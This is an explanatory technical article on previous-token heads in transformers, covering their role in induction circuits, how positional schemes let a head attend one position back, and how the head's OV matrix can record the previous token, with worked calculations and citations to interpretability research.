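# Previous-token heads: how a transformer attends one position back and records the token it finds there

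## What a previous-token head does in a two-layer transformer

A previous-token head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. At each position in a text, it attends one position back and adds a record of the token there to the vector the network keeps for the current position. It is best known for its role in copying. When a sequence from earlier in the text starts again, a later component called an induction head uses these records to continue it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues first described this pair of heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which Anthropic published on 22 December 2021. They traced the mechanism in a model with only two layers.

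### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. In training, the model learns a vector for each token, called its embedding, and we write $e_A$ for the embedding of token A. For every position $i$ in a sequence, the model keeps a vector $x_i$, which starts as the embedding of the token there. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, and the running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one number, a logit, for each vocabulary entry. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

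Layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still describes the stream as the input embedding plus the outputs of all components so far. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, the stream has 768 dimensions, and a single attention head writes into only 64 of them. The vector at one position can therefore hold its own token's embedding in some directions and different information in others. A set of directions that serves one such purpose is called a subspace.

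An ordinary transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Elhage and colleagues removed the MLPs to get "attention-only" models and left layer normalization, a rescaling step, out of their equations. The account below omits both.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side. Each head has four weight matrices. Three of them turn the stream at a position into a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A causal mask then sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so that no position can draw on tokens that the model has yet to predict. Softmax turns the remaining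 scores $s_{ij}$ into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

These weights are the attention pattern. The head averages the values with them, multiplies the average by its fourth matrix, $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream. Elhage and colleagues collapse these steps into one expression for the head's output at position $i$:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

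The query and key matrices also combine into one. Up to the constant divisor, the score is $s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, with $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. The QK matrix therefore determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it writes once it attends there. In an ideal previous-token head, the weight $A_{i,i-1}$ is 1 and all other weights are 0, so the sum reduces to $W_{OV}\, x_{i-1}$.

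### The sequence A B C A

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task that the two heads solve together as returning, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. At the end of "A B C A", the answer is B. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) gives the everyday example "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", where the natural next word is "Susie". A model could have stored that pairing in its weights during training, but the induction circuit needs no stored pairing and works for any A and B, including names that never occurred in the training text.

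Suppose the sequence begins with a special start token, as it did in Elhage and colleagues' models. The previous-token head sits in layer 0, the first layer. Write $w_A = W_{OV}\, e_A$ for the vector that it writes when it attends to an A. With position left out for the moment, the stream after layer 0 looks like this:

| Position | Token | Stream after layer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | $e_{start} + w_{start}$ |
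| 1 | A | $e_A + w_{start}$ |
| 2 | B | $e_B + w_A$ |
| 3 | C | $e_C + w_B$ |
| 4 | A | $e_A + w_C$ |

Position 2 now holds the embedding of B and, next to it, a mark that means "the token before this one was A". (The start token earns its place here. Position 0 has nothing before it, so softmax puts all its weight on position 0 itself. Without a start token that would happen to the first A, which would then carry a false record of an A in front of it.)

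In layer 1 the induction head builds its query at position 4 from $e_A + w_C$ and compares it with a key from every position up to that one. Since each side is a sum of two vectors, the score multiplies out into four terms, an expansion that Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) write out in full in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. The term that matters pairs the current token's embedding with the earlier position's record. With $W'_{QK}$ for the induction head's QK matrix and $t_{j-1}$ for the token just before position $j$, it is

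$$e_A^\top\; W'_{QK}\, W_{OV}\; e_{t_{j-1}}$$

Training has to shape the product $W'_{QK} W_{OV}$ so that this number is large when the two tokens are the same and small when they differ. The number is then largest at position 2, the only position with an A just before it, and softmax gives that position most of the attention. The induction head's OV matrix maps the vector there to an output that raises the logit of B. Since that vector is $e_B + w_A$, the matrix must pass on $e_B$, the part that stands for B, and mostly ignore $w_A$, the record that drew the attention. It can do so only to the extent that the two parts lie in different subspaces.

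Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition because a later head builds its keys from an earlier head's output. Heads can also compose through the query or the value. In a left-to-right model, composing through the key is natural because the current token's own embedding can supply the query, and only the key needs information from another position. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examines masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks and can use context on both sides. A blank has no token of its own to match, and in these models the layer-0 neighbour heads contribute to both the query at the blank and the key at the position the model copies from.

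### Why the second head needs the first

Without the records, the key at position 2 depends on B alone. Changing the first A to a D, which gives "D B C A", therefore leaves the score from the last position to B unchanged, although B is no longer the right answer. In the original sequence, a lone head can match the last A with the first, but it then attends to position 1, one place too early, and copies A instead of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the first head makes it possible for the second to attend to tokens "based on what happened before them, rather than their own content".

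Adding heads to the same layer helps little, because they run in parallel and none can read another's output. Sanford and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Their proof uses a sequence of $k$ pairs followed by a question mark. The second member of each pair is an arbitrary bit. The first member is 0, except in one pair, where it is a question mark. The correct output at the final question mark is the bit that follows the earlier one.

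In a one-layer transformer, a head's contribution at the last position is a ratio of two sums with one term per position, and the term for a given bit does not depend on the token before it. The bits therefore affect the answer only through a few totals per head. With $h$ heads, $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of numerical precision, those totals can hold on the order of $hmp$ bits. The question mark could have come before any of the $k$ bits, so the totals would have to preserve all of them, and $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of the length. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, cites the same limit to explain why its induction construction needs more than one layer.

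The theorem does not rule out a large single layer doing the task on short inputs. But Gonon and colleagues found that their one-layer models never learned a continuous version of the task, while models with 2 to 32 layers did.

### Three ways of supplying position

To attend one step back, the layer-0 head needs information about position, which token embeddings alone do not provide. The vector $e_A$ is the same at positions 1 and 4, so a first-layer score computed from embeddings is the same for two given tokens whether they are adjacent or a thousand places apart. There are three usual ways to give the model information about position.

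The oldest method of encoding position adds a positional embedding $p_i$, a vector that stands for position $i$, to the token's embedding at the start, so that $x_i = e_{t_i} + p_i$. GPT-2 uses this method. Everything that reads the residual stream can then use position, including the OV matrix. A head that attends one step back therefore copies the previous token's position along with the token, which allows a second way of doing induction, by arithmetic on positions.

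Elhage and colleagues used another scheme in their own models, adding the positional vectors only to the inputs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, immediately before the multiplication. A head can still use position to choose where it attends, but its values are computed from the residual stream alone, to which this scheme adds no positional information.

Rotary embeddings, which the Llama models use, add no vector at all. They rotate each query and each key, two coordinates at a time, through angles proportional to the position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

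$$(R_i\, q)^\top (R_j\, k) = q^\top R_{j-i}\, k$$

so position affects the score only through the offset between the two places. As in the second scheme, the stream itself receives no positional vector. A head that should attend at an offset of exactly one has an obvious handle in the rotary case. With the two additive schemes the offset is only implicit in a pair of absolute positions, and the QK matrix has to extract it.

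### The previous-token score

Researchers identify previous-token heads with a simple measurement. They run the model on some sequences, take the attention that the head gives from each position to the one just before it, and average:

$$\text{previous-token score} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=2}^{T+1} A_{t,\,t-1}$$

Gonon and colleagues use this form for a sequence of $T+1$ tokens. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, had already defined the score as the average attention from position $i$ to position $i-1$, so a perfect previous-token head scores 1. The study ranked the model's heads by this score on sequences of random tokens, which prevent grammar and meaning from influencing the attention.

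Even an untrained head scores above 0, though, because it spreads its attention almost evenly over the earlier positions. Gonon and colleagues calculate that such a head scores about $(\ln T)/T$. The exact sum behind that approximation gives 0.34 for $T = 8$ and less than 0.01 for $T = 1024$. (The formula leaves out the attention a position can give to itself, which would lower the first figure to 0.23.) A score of 0.3 therefore stands out on a thousand tokens, but not on a handful.

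Being a previous-token head is a matter of degree, with no natural threshold. *Interpretability in the Wild* identifies two heads of GPT-2 small as the highest scorers, head 11 of layer 4 and head 2 of layer 2. Yamagiwa and colleagues also apply the label to other heads among the top ten of the same model's 144. Even the head in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model attended partly to the current token and the token two back. A head can contribute usefully to an induction circuit even if it also attends to positions other than the previous one.

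The score also depends only on the attention pattern, not on what the head writes. Two heads could both attend perfectly to the previous position, with one writing a clearly different vector for each token and the other writing nearly the same vector for all of them. They would get the same score, but the second would be useless for induction. Some overlap between the vectors is unavoidable, because 64 dimensions have room for at most 64 mutually perpendicular vectors and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. Explaining a previous-token head therefore means explaining both how its QK matrix and the model's positional scheme together single out the previous position, and how distinctly its OV matrix records the token there in a residual stream that already holds much other information.

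## How positional information can point a head one position back

Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, writes the attention pattern of an ideal previous-token head as a matrix with ones directly below the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and inserts it by hand into a toy induction circuit. A transformer has to compute this matrix from queries and keys, and it can only approximate it because softmax never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The constructions below choose the weights by hand, first for positional vectors that the model adds to its inputs and then for rotary embeddings. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

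### Four terms in the score

Take a model that adds positional embeddings, so that $x_i = e_{t_i} + p_i$. Write $W$ for the head's QK matrix, with the constant divisor folded in. The score multiplies out into four terms:

$$s_{ij} = \underbrace{e_{t_i}^\top W e_{t_j}}_{\text{token-token}} + \underbrace{e_{t_i}^\top W p_j}_{\text{token-position}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top W e_{t_j}}_{\text{position-token}} + \underbrace{p_i^\top W p_j}_{\text{position-position}}$$

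The same expansion holds if the model adds the positional vectors only to the inputs of the query and key matrices, as Elhage and colleagues' models do.

The token-token term does not depend on distance. The token-position term depends on the key's position but not the query's, and the position-token term is the reverse. Only the position-position term depends on both $i$ and $j$, so only it can track the distance between them, as *Momentum Attention* (2026) points out for sinusoidal embeddings. *DeBERTa* (2020), which uses the same four-way split, argues that the position-to-content term matters too. But its position vectors represent relative distances, so its mixed terms contain the offset, unlike mixed terms built from absolute positions.

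A sequence that repeats one token, A A A A A A, shows why the other three terms alone cannot make a head always attend one position back. The token-token and position-token terms are equal for every key, so they don't affect the softmax, which depends only on differences between scores. The token-position term depends only on the key's position $j$, so it can be written as $f(j)$. To attend one back from position 5, the head needs $f(4) > f(5)$, but to attend one back from position 6, it needs $f(5) > f(4)$, which contradicts the first condition.

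The position-position term therefore has to favor position $i-1$, and on ordinary text it has to do so by more than the differences the other three terms create between keys. If the position-position term is at least $\Delta$ larger for position $i-1$ than for any other position, and the sum of the other three varies by at most $b$ across keys, then position $i-1$ still has the highest score by at least $\Delta - b$ whenever $\Delta > b$.

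### How large the lead must be

Suppose the head can attend to $N$ positions, and the previous one leads all the others by the same gap $g$. Softmax then gives it the weight

$$A_{i,i-1} = \frac{1}{1 + (N-1)\,e^{-g}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \ln\!\left((N-1)\,\frac{A_{i,i-1}}{1-A_{i,i-1}}\right)$$

With 256 positions and a target of 99%, the gap is $\ln(255 \times 99) \approx 10.1$.

| Positions | Gap for 90% | Gap for 99% |
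|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 256 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| 4,096 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 131,072 | 14.0 | 16.4 |

Each doubling of the context adds only about 0.7 to the required gap, so longer contexts make the task only slightly harder. These gaps are measured after dividing the dot products by the square root of the head's dimension. In a head with 64 dimensions the divisor is 8, so the raw dot products must differ by about 81 to give a gap of 10.1.

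In practice, the competing positions do not all have the same score. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) prove in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that the formula then gives a lower bound on the attention, as long as $g$ is the smallest gap.

### A lookup table of neighbouring positions

The most direct construction stores every pair of neighbouring positions in the QK matrix. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, write it down for a simplified two-layer transformer, and found that training produced something close to it. For positions 0 to $T-1$, and with a scale $\beta$ in front, it is

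$$W = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top, \qquad p_i^\top W p_j = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} (p_i \cdot p_t)(p_{t-1} \cdot p_j)$$

If the position vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, the first factor is zero unless $t = i$, and the second is zero unless $t - 1 = j$. The score is therefore $\beta$ when $j = i-1$ and 0 for every other position, so the gap equals $\beta$. With 256 positions, setting $\beta$ to 10.1 puts 99% of the attention on the previous position.

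The QK matrix can also include the reversed pairs $p_{t-1}\, p_t^\top$, which make it symmetric. Position $i$ then also scores highly against position $i+1$, but this does no harm because the causal mask hides position $i+1$. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) finds that the strongest previous-token heads of three pretrained models with learned positions, including GPT-2 small, have QK matrices closer to this symmetric form. Training does not reach this form easily, though. When Li trained small models with a penalty on any asymmetry, they took 2.9 times as long to form the induction circuit.

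Perpendicular vectors are a luxury, since $T$ of them need $T$ dimensions. Bietti and colleagues use 256 positions and only 128 dimensions, with random position vectors. Two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.09 here. The right entry still contributes 1, but chance overlaps now give every wrong key a small random score as well. For a wrong key $j$, two terms of the sum contain one factor equal to 1 and one chance overlap. The remaining terms, roughly $T$ of them, are products of two overlaps, each about $1/d$ in size and random in sign. Together they produce noise with a standard deviation of about

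$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d} + \frac{T}{d^2}} \approx 0.18$$

The table still works, but with a smaller margin. If the noise is roughly normal, the scale needed for a typical position to put 99% of its attention on the previous token rises from 10.1 to about 12.6. As the context grows, the $T/d^2$ term dominates, and the table fails well before $T$ reaches $d^2$.

Rank is the other constraint. Each stored pair adds a matrix of rank 1, so an exact table for $T$ perpendicular positions has rank $T-1$, and this grows in step with the context. A head's QK matrix cannot have a rank above the dimension of its queries and keys. GPT-2 small has 1,024 positions and heads of 64 dimensions, so 1,023 pairs would have to share a matrix of rank 64. (Bietti and colleagues avoid the tightest version of this by giving their single head the full 128 dimensions.)

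A head that tolerates some overlap can use fewer dimensions. If the position vectors are perpendicular, $W_Q$ can map position $i$ to a random $k$-dimensional code while $W_K$ maps position $i-1$ to the same code. Different codes overlap by about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 0.125 for 64 dimensions. To keep the largest overlap under a fixed limit, $k$ needs to grow only as the logarithm of $T$.

No version of the table has an entry for a position that never occurred in training. Singh and colleagues trained a one-layer, one-head model with learned positional embeddings to output the token just before the last one. The training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. On longer sequences, accuracy dropped to about 0.07, compared with 0.05 for guessing. Training never updates the embedding of position 30, for example, so nothing in that embedding identifies position 29 as its neighbour. Stretching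 or interpolating the trained embeddings afterwards did not help.

### One rotation for every position

The table has to store each pair separately because random position vectors have no common structure. Sinusoidal embeddings do. They represent position $i$ by a cosine and a sine for each of $n$ frequencies:

$$p_i = (\cos \omega_1 i,\ \sin \omega_1 i,\ \ldots,\ \cos \omega_n i,\ \sin \omega_n i)$$

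Each pair is a point on a circle at angle $\omega_m i$. Stepping back one position turns that point back by $\omega_m$, whatever $i$ is. A single matrix $M$, made of one 2×2 rotation per frequency, therefore satisfies $M p_i = p_{i-1}$ for every position, and $M^k$ steps back $k$ positions. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) treat $M$ as one of the elementary operations from which attention heads build induction circuits.

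Setting $W = \lambda M^\top$ gives

$$p_i^\top W p_j = \lambda\, (M p_i)^\top p_j = \lambda\; p_{i-1} \cdot p_j = \lambda \sum_{m=1}^{n} \cos\big(\omega_m (i - 1 - j)\big)$$

where the last step uses $\cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b = \cos(a-b)$. Every cosine equals 1 at $j = i-1$, so the score has its maximum there. The rank is $2n$ and does not depend on the length of the context. Exercises that Transformer Circuits published to accompany Elhage and colleagues' paper ask the reader to build such a head with queries and keys of only four dimensions, which means two frequencies.

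The drawback of such a small matrix is that the score varies smoothly with position. Cosine is an even function, so positions equally far on either side of $i-1$ get the same score. The current token, at $j = i$, therefore always ties with the token two back, at $j = i-2$, and they tie for second place unless the curve has another high peak further away.

Take frequencies of 2, 1 and 0.5 radians per token, and a query with ten positions to choose from. Before scaling, the previous token scores 3 and its two neighbours score $\cos 2 + \cos 1 + \cos 0.5 \approx 1.00$. With $\lambda = 1$ the previous token gets 65% of the attention. To reach 90%, the rivals' exponentials must add up to one ninth of the previous token's, and solving for the scale numerically gives $\lambda \approx 1.7$:

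| Key position | Score before scaling | Attention at $\lambda = 1.7$ |
|---|---|---|
| $i$ | 1.00 | 3.0% |
| $i-1$ | 3.00 | 90.3% |
| $i-2$ | 1.00 | 3.0% |
| $i-3$ | −0.53 | 0.2% |
| $i-4$ | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| $i-5$ | −1.22 | 0.1% |
| $i-6$ | −1.36 | 0.1% |
| $i-7$ | 0.81 | 2.2% |
| $i-8$ | −0.05 | 0.5% |
| $i-9$ | −1.76 | 0.0% |

The curve has a small bump at $i-7$ but rises much higher farther back, because all three cosines return to their starting point after $4\pi \approx 12.6$ positions and the whole curve repeats. The keys at $i-13$ and $i-14$ score 2.23 and 2.53, and once the query can attend to them, the previous token's share of attention falls to 54%. The key at $i-26$ scores 2.95, and keeping 90% of the attention on the previous token against that key alone would take a scale of about 48.

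Singh and colleagues' condition for a unique peak is that no whole number of positions turns every frequency through complete circles. The example satisfies this condition, since no positive whole number is a multiple of $4\pi$. It still fails on a context of 15 tokens, so a usable head must avoid near repeats as well as exact ones.

The standard recipe uses many more frequencies, spaced geometrically from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000, which together have no short period. But most of them do little to separate neighbouring tokens. A frequency $\omega$ adds $1 - \cos\omega$ to the score gap between the previous token and the tokens on either side of it, which is 0.46 for a frequency of 1 and 0.005 for a frequency of 0.1. With 32 frequencies weighted equally, the previous token scores 32 and its neighbours score 30.9. To attend exactly one position back, a head should therefore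 put most of its weight on the fast frequencies, and enough on somewhat slower ones to suppress the repeats.

### The same curve from rotary embeddings

With rotary embeddings the score is $q^\top R_{j-i}\, k$, which has no separate position-position term. Suppose every token produces the same query $\psi$ and the same key $R_1 \psi$, which is the query turned forward by one position. Then

$$s_{ij} = \psi^\top R_{j-i} R_1\, \psi = \psi^\top R_{j-i+1}\, \psi = \sum_m a_m \cos\big(\omega_m (i-1-j)\big)$$

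where $a_m$ is the squared length of $\psi$ in the pair of coordinates that turns at frequency $\omega_m$. This is the sinusoidal curve again, with an adjustable weight on each frequency and the same tie between neighbours.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, use this construction to prove that one rotary head can attend one position back as sharply as desired over any fixed length. Their argument needs only one frequency. A whole number of steps of 1 radian never adds up to a whole number of turns, so the peak is unique, and lengthening $\psi$ pushes the attention towards 1. They also prove that a single head with no positional encoding cannot do it. In the sequence "start A A", the two As have identical keys, so neither can get more than half the attention. (Their proof covers a head operating in isolation;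 later layers can infer position from the causal mask.)

The existence proof does not show that one frequency is enough in practice. With a single frequency of 1 radian per token, the token 44 places before the previous one scores only 0.016% less than the peak, because 44 steps come within 0.02 radians of seven full turns. To keep 90% of the attention on the previous token rather than that one, the squared length of $\psi$ would have to be about 14,000, so a workable head needs a mix of frequencies here too.

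In the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found two heads out of 16 that stand out for using the highest frequencies. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous one. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) call a head positional if its attention stays on the same positions when tokens are swapped around. Across models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families, they found that this behaviour was associated with moderately high frequencies, but the very highest were associated with nearly uniform attention. A plausible reason is that a component with a frequency near 1 repeats about every six tokens, so it cannot single out one position unless it is combined with slower components.

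Li looks at the rotary score from another side. With $\delta = j - i$, each cosine in the curve splits into two parts:

$$\cos\big(\omega(\delta+1)\big) = \cos\omega\,\cos\omega\delta \;-\; \sin\omega\,\sin\omega\delta$$

The first part is the same for a token ahead and a token equally far behind. The second, the sine part, changes sign between them, which shifts the peak from the current token to the previous one. When Li removed the sine part from the strongest previous-token head of Pythia-410m, a small open language model, the peak one position back flattened and the model's loss on repeated sequences rose from 0.52 to 2.24.

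A rotary head can point one position back without the sine part because of the causal mask. For example, the curve $3\cos(0.5\delta) - \cos(2\delta)$ has no sine part. It is 2.0 at the current token, 3.05 one place away in either direction and 2.27 two places away. The mask hides the next token, and among the ten nearest earlier tokens the curve is highest at the previous one. Li trained small rotary models with a penalty that drove the sine part to zero, and they formed a previous-token head with a cosine-only curve of this general kind, though the head took about 1.4 times as long as usual to form.

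Singh and colleagues found a third solution. They trained one-head rotary models to fetch the token one, two or three places back, then averaged the queries and keys over all tokens to isolate the effect of position on attention scores. This positional score peaked exactly at the target for two and three places back, as in Barbero and colleagues' construction, but at the current token for one place back. The one-back head still attended most to the previous token at every length and in every training run. According to Singh and colleagues, it does so by using content to suppress the current token. The query and key at the current position always come from the same token, so a QK matrix that gives identical tokens low scores will lower the current position's score, leaving the previous position's score the highest.

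Position does not always have to supply the previous token's whole lead over the current one. A token-dependent part of the score can break the tie between them, provided adjacent tokens are usually different. This should work less well on the repeated sequence A A A A, where the previous and current tokens are identical. In Singh and colleagues' data, which consist of random draws from 20 tokens, adjacent tokens match only one time in 20.

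### What blurs the pattern

All of these constructions treat the tokens as irrelevant, or as noise. In a trained head they are neither. Softmax exponentiates the score, so terms that add in the score multiply in the attention. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) uses this to write the first-layer attention of GPT-2 small as a positional kernel, which depends mainly on the two positions, times a content factor for the token at the key:

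$$A_{ij} \propto \text{pos}_{ij} \times \text{content}_{ij}$$

If a head has a gap of 10.1 over 256 positions, the odds in favour of the previous token are 99 to 1. If that token's content factor lowers its score by 4.6, the odds fall by a factor of 99 and its share drops to 50%. A token elsewhere would have to gain 10.1 to match the previous token's original score. An unusual token therefore disrupts the head more in the previous position than anywhere else.

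The construction for a rotary head assumes that every token gives the same query and the same key. A matrix can produce a constant output from varying embeddings only if they share a common component. In Singh and colleagues' one-back models, the component common to all tokens accounted for about 69% of the squared length of the keys and 68% of that of the queries, and the rest varied with the token.

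Some heads use this dependence. Barbero and colleagues describe one in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the start token. The head uses the highest frequencies to pick out the previous position, and the researchers believe a band of low frequencies keeps its attention on the start token when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

Head size also limits sharpness. A head with 64 dimensions can use at most 32 rotary frequencies, and any dimensions it uses for token content are unavailable for position. Singh and colleagues measured the effect in a task where the current token determines whether to fetch the token one place back or three back. On sequences of 48 tokens, peak attention was 0.69 with all 64 dimensions in one head and 0.30 when they were split among four heads, leaving eight frequencies each.

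Their plain one-back head was not especially sharp either. The curve they fitted to its peak attention gives about 94% at length 12 and 54% at length 48. This corresponds to an average gap of roughly 3.8, far below the 10.1 calculated above. The model still output the right token 83% of the time at length 48, which is three times the length of the longest sequence it had trained on.

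## How the output matrix can record the previous token

Once a head attends one position back, its OV matrix determines what it adds to the stream at the current position. Suppose the attention is perfect and the model adds positional embeddings to the stream. After the head has acted, position $i$ holds

$$x_i = \underbrace{e_{t_i}}_{\text{current token}} + \underbrace{p_i}_{\text{its position}} + \underbrace{W_{OV}\,e_{t_{i-1}}}_{\text{previous token}} + \underbrace{W_{OV}\,p_{i-1}}_{\text{its position}}$$

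Rotary models and Elhage and colleagues' models don't have the two positional terms. Later layers receive only the sum of all the terms, so the head must write the previous token in a form that they can separate from the rest.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the induction circuit into five computations. In one, the induction head reads its query, key and value from the correct subspaces. This requires the previous-token head to write distinguishable vectors for different tokens, and these vectors must not resemble the embedding of the current token. The induction head also needs a QK matrix that gives a high score when the recorded token equals the token at the query.

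### Why a plain copy fails

The simplest OV matrix is the identity, which copies the embedding unchanged. With this matrix, "A then B" leaves $e_B + e_A$ at the second position, and "B then A" leaves $e_A + e_B$, which is the same vector. The positional terms are also the same if the two pairs occupy the same positions in the sequence, so nothing that reads only this vector can recover the order.

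In the sequence "A B C A", this breaks induction. Suppose the induction head's score is 1 for every position whose vector contains $e_A$, and 0 otherwise:

| Position | Token | Stream after a plain copy | Score for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | $e_A + e_{start}$ | 1 |
| 2 | B | $e_B + e_A$ | 1 |
| 3 | C | $e_C + e_B$ | 0 |
| 4 | A | $e_A + e_C$ | 1 |

If the head divides its attention among the three tied positions, the average contains $e_A$ three times and $e_B$ once, so the model predicts A instead of B.

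A real head is too narrow to copy a whole embedding. If it has 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768, it can at best apply a projection $P$ that copies 64 dimensions and drops the rest. The orders AB and BA then give $e_B + Pe_A$ and $e_A + Pe_B$, which differ in the other 704 dimensions but are identical in the 64 where the head writes its record.

Subtracting the previous token's embedding works better than adding it. With $W_{OV} = -I$, the sequence "A then B" gives $e_B - e_A$ at position 2, so an induction head whose query matches $-e_A$ matches only that position. But when a token follows itself, the two embeddings cancel to zero, and neither is recorded.

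A plain sum does preserve which two tokens are present. Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, trained one-layer transformers on inputs in which each slot was the sum of two GPT-2 embeddings. The model had to find the slot that contained a certain token and output the other token in that slot, and the best models reached nearly perfect accuracy. Unlike induction, this task didn't depend on the order of the two tokens.

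### Remapping the token into other directions

Bietti and colleagues avoid the confusion by using a random OV matrix. In their simplified transformer, they set the first layer's value and output matrices to random numbers and never train them. The head then writes a "remapped" version of each embedding, which points in a new direction.

To see why this works, take an embedding $e$ of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and a matrix $W$ whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Each coordinate of $We$ has variance $1/d$, and there are $d$ of them, so the length of $We$ is close to 1. Its dot product with the original is

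$$e^\top W e = \sum_{k,l} e_k W_{kl}\, e_l, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k,l} e_k^2 e_l^2 = \frac{1}{d}$$

The dot product of $We$ with $e$ therefore has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions. The same calculation applies to any other token's embedding, so $We$ is nearly perpendicular to every embedding in the vocabulary, including $e$.

Because the same matrix acts on every token, the dot product of $We_A$ and $We_B$ also stays within about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the dot product of $e_A$ and $e_B$, so tokens with clearly different embeddings get clearly different records. "A then B" gives $e_B + We_A$ and "B then A" gives $e_A + We_B$. These sums are nearly perpendicular, whereas the plain copy made them identical.

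The induction head still needs a way to recognize a remapped token. Bietti and colleagues give it a lookup table, built like their table of neighbouring positions:

$$W'_{QK} = \sum_{k} e_k\,(W_{OV}\,e_k)^\top$$

where $k$ runs over the tokens that the circuit should handle. A query containing $e_A$ selects the entry for A, and the matrix then compares $W_{OV}\,e_A$ with each position. The score is about 1 at the position after A. At A itself it is close to 0, because $e_A$ and its own remapped version are nearly perpendicular.

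If the embeddings point evenly in all directions, the sum of all the $e_k e_k^\top$ is a multiple of the identity, and the table reduces to a multiple of $W_{OV}^\top$. The induction head can therefore match every token with one matrix, the transpose of the one the earlier head used to write. The product $W'_{QK} W_{OV}$ is then close to a multiple of the identity plus noise. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, looked for this form in a small model they trained to copy repeated sequences. A strong diagonal appeared abruptly in the product at around step 2,000, just as the model began to copy sequences from a distribution it had not trained on.

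A random matrix can therefore record the previous token well enough, as long as the later head learns to read the record. But the task is easy in Bietti and colleagues' model, because its vocabulary has 65 characters and its head has 128 dimensions, so every record can be perpendicular to every other.

### Fitting 50,000 tokens into 64 dimensions

Each head of GPT-2 small writes all its vectors in one 64-dimensional subspace. The records of about 50,000 tokens have to fit into those 64 dimensions, so they must overlap. In larger trained models, Song and colleagues found a subspace that many previous-token heads share, while *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found weak evidence that different heads use largely distinct subspaces.

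If the records are random vectors of length 1, the overlap between two of them is typically $1/\sqrt{64} = 1/8$. A given token has about 50,000 chances to overlap more than that with some other token. The usual estimate for the largest of $N$ chance overlaps is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 10.8}{64}} \approx 0.58$$

This estimate is slightly pessimistic. Under the exact distribution of dot products in 64 dimensions, the largest chance overlap is about 0.50 for a typical token and about 0.67 for the worst pair in the vocabulary. Both are well below 1, which is a token's overlap with its own record.

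The induction head divides its attention only among tokens in the current context, as Adler points out for a similar construction, so the margin is usually wider in practice. Among 1,024 different tokens, the largest chance overlap is about 0.39. If every non-matching token scored exactly 0, the head would need to multiply its scores by 11.5 to put 99% of its attention on a match in a context of 1,024 tokens. With random overlaps of 1/8, the multiplier rises only to about 12.8.

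As with random codes for positions, the width needed to distinguish the records grows only as the logarithm of their number. Softmax adds a further requirement if the codes have a fixed size. Adler's construction gives each token a random code of $d_k$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, so the code's dot product with itself is $d_k$. With 64 dimensions, the standard division by $\sqrt{64}$ reduces a matching score of 64 to 8, which is less than the 11.5 above, so the head needs larger weights or more dimensions.

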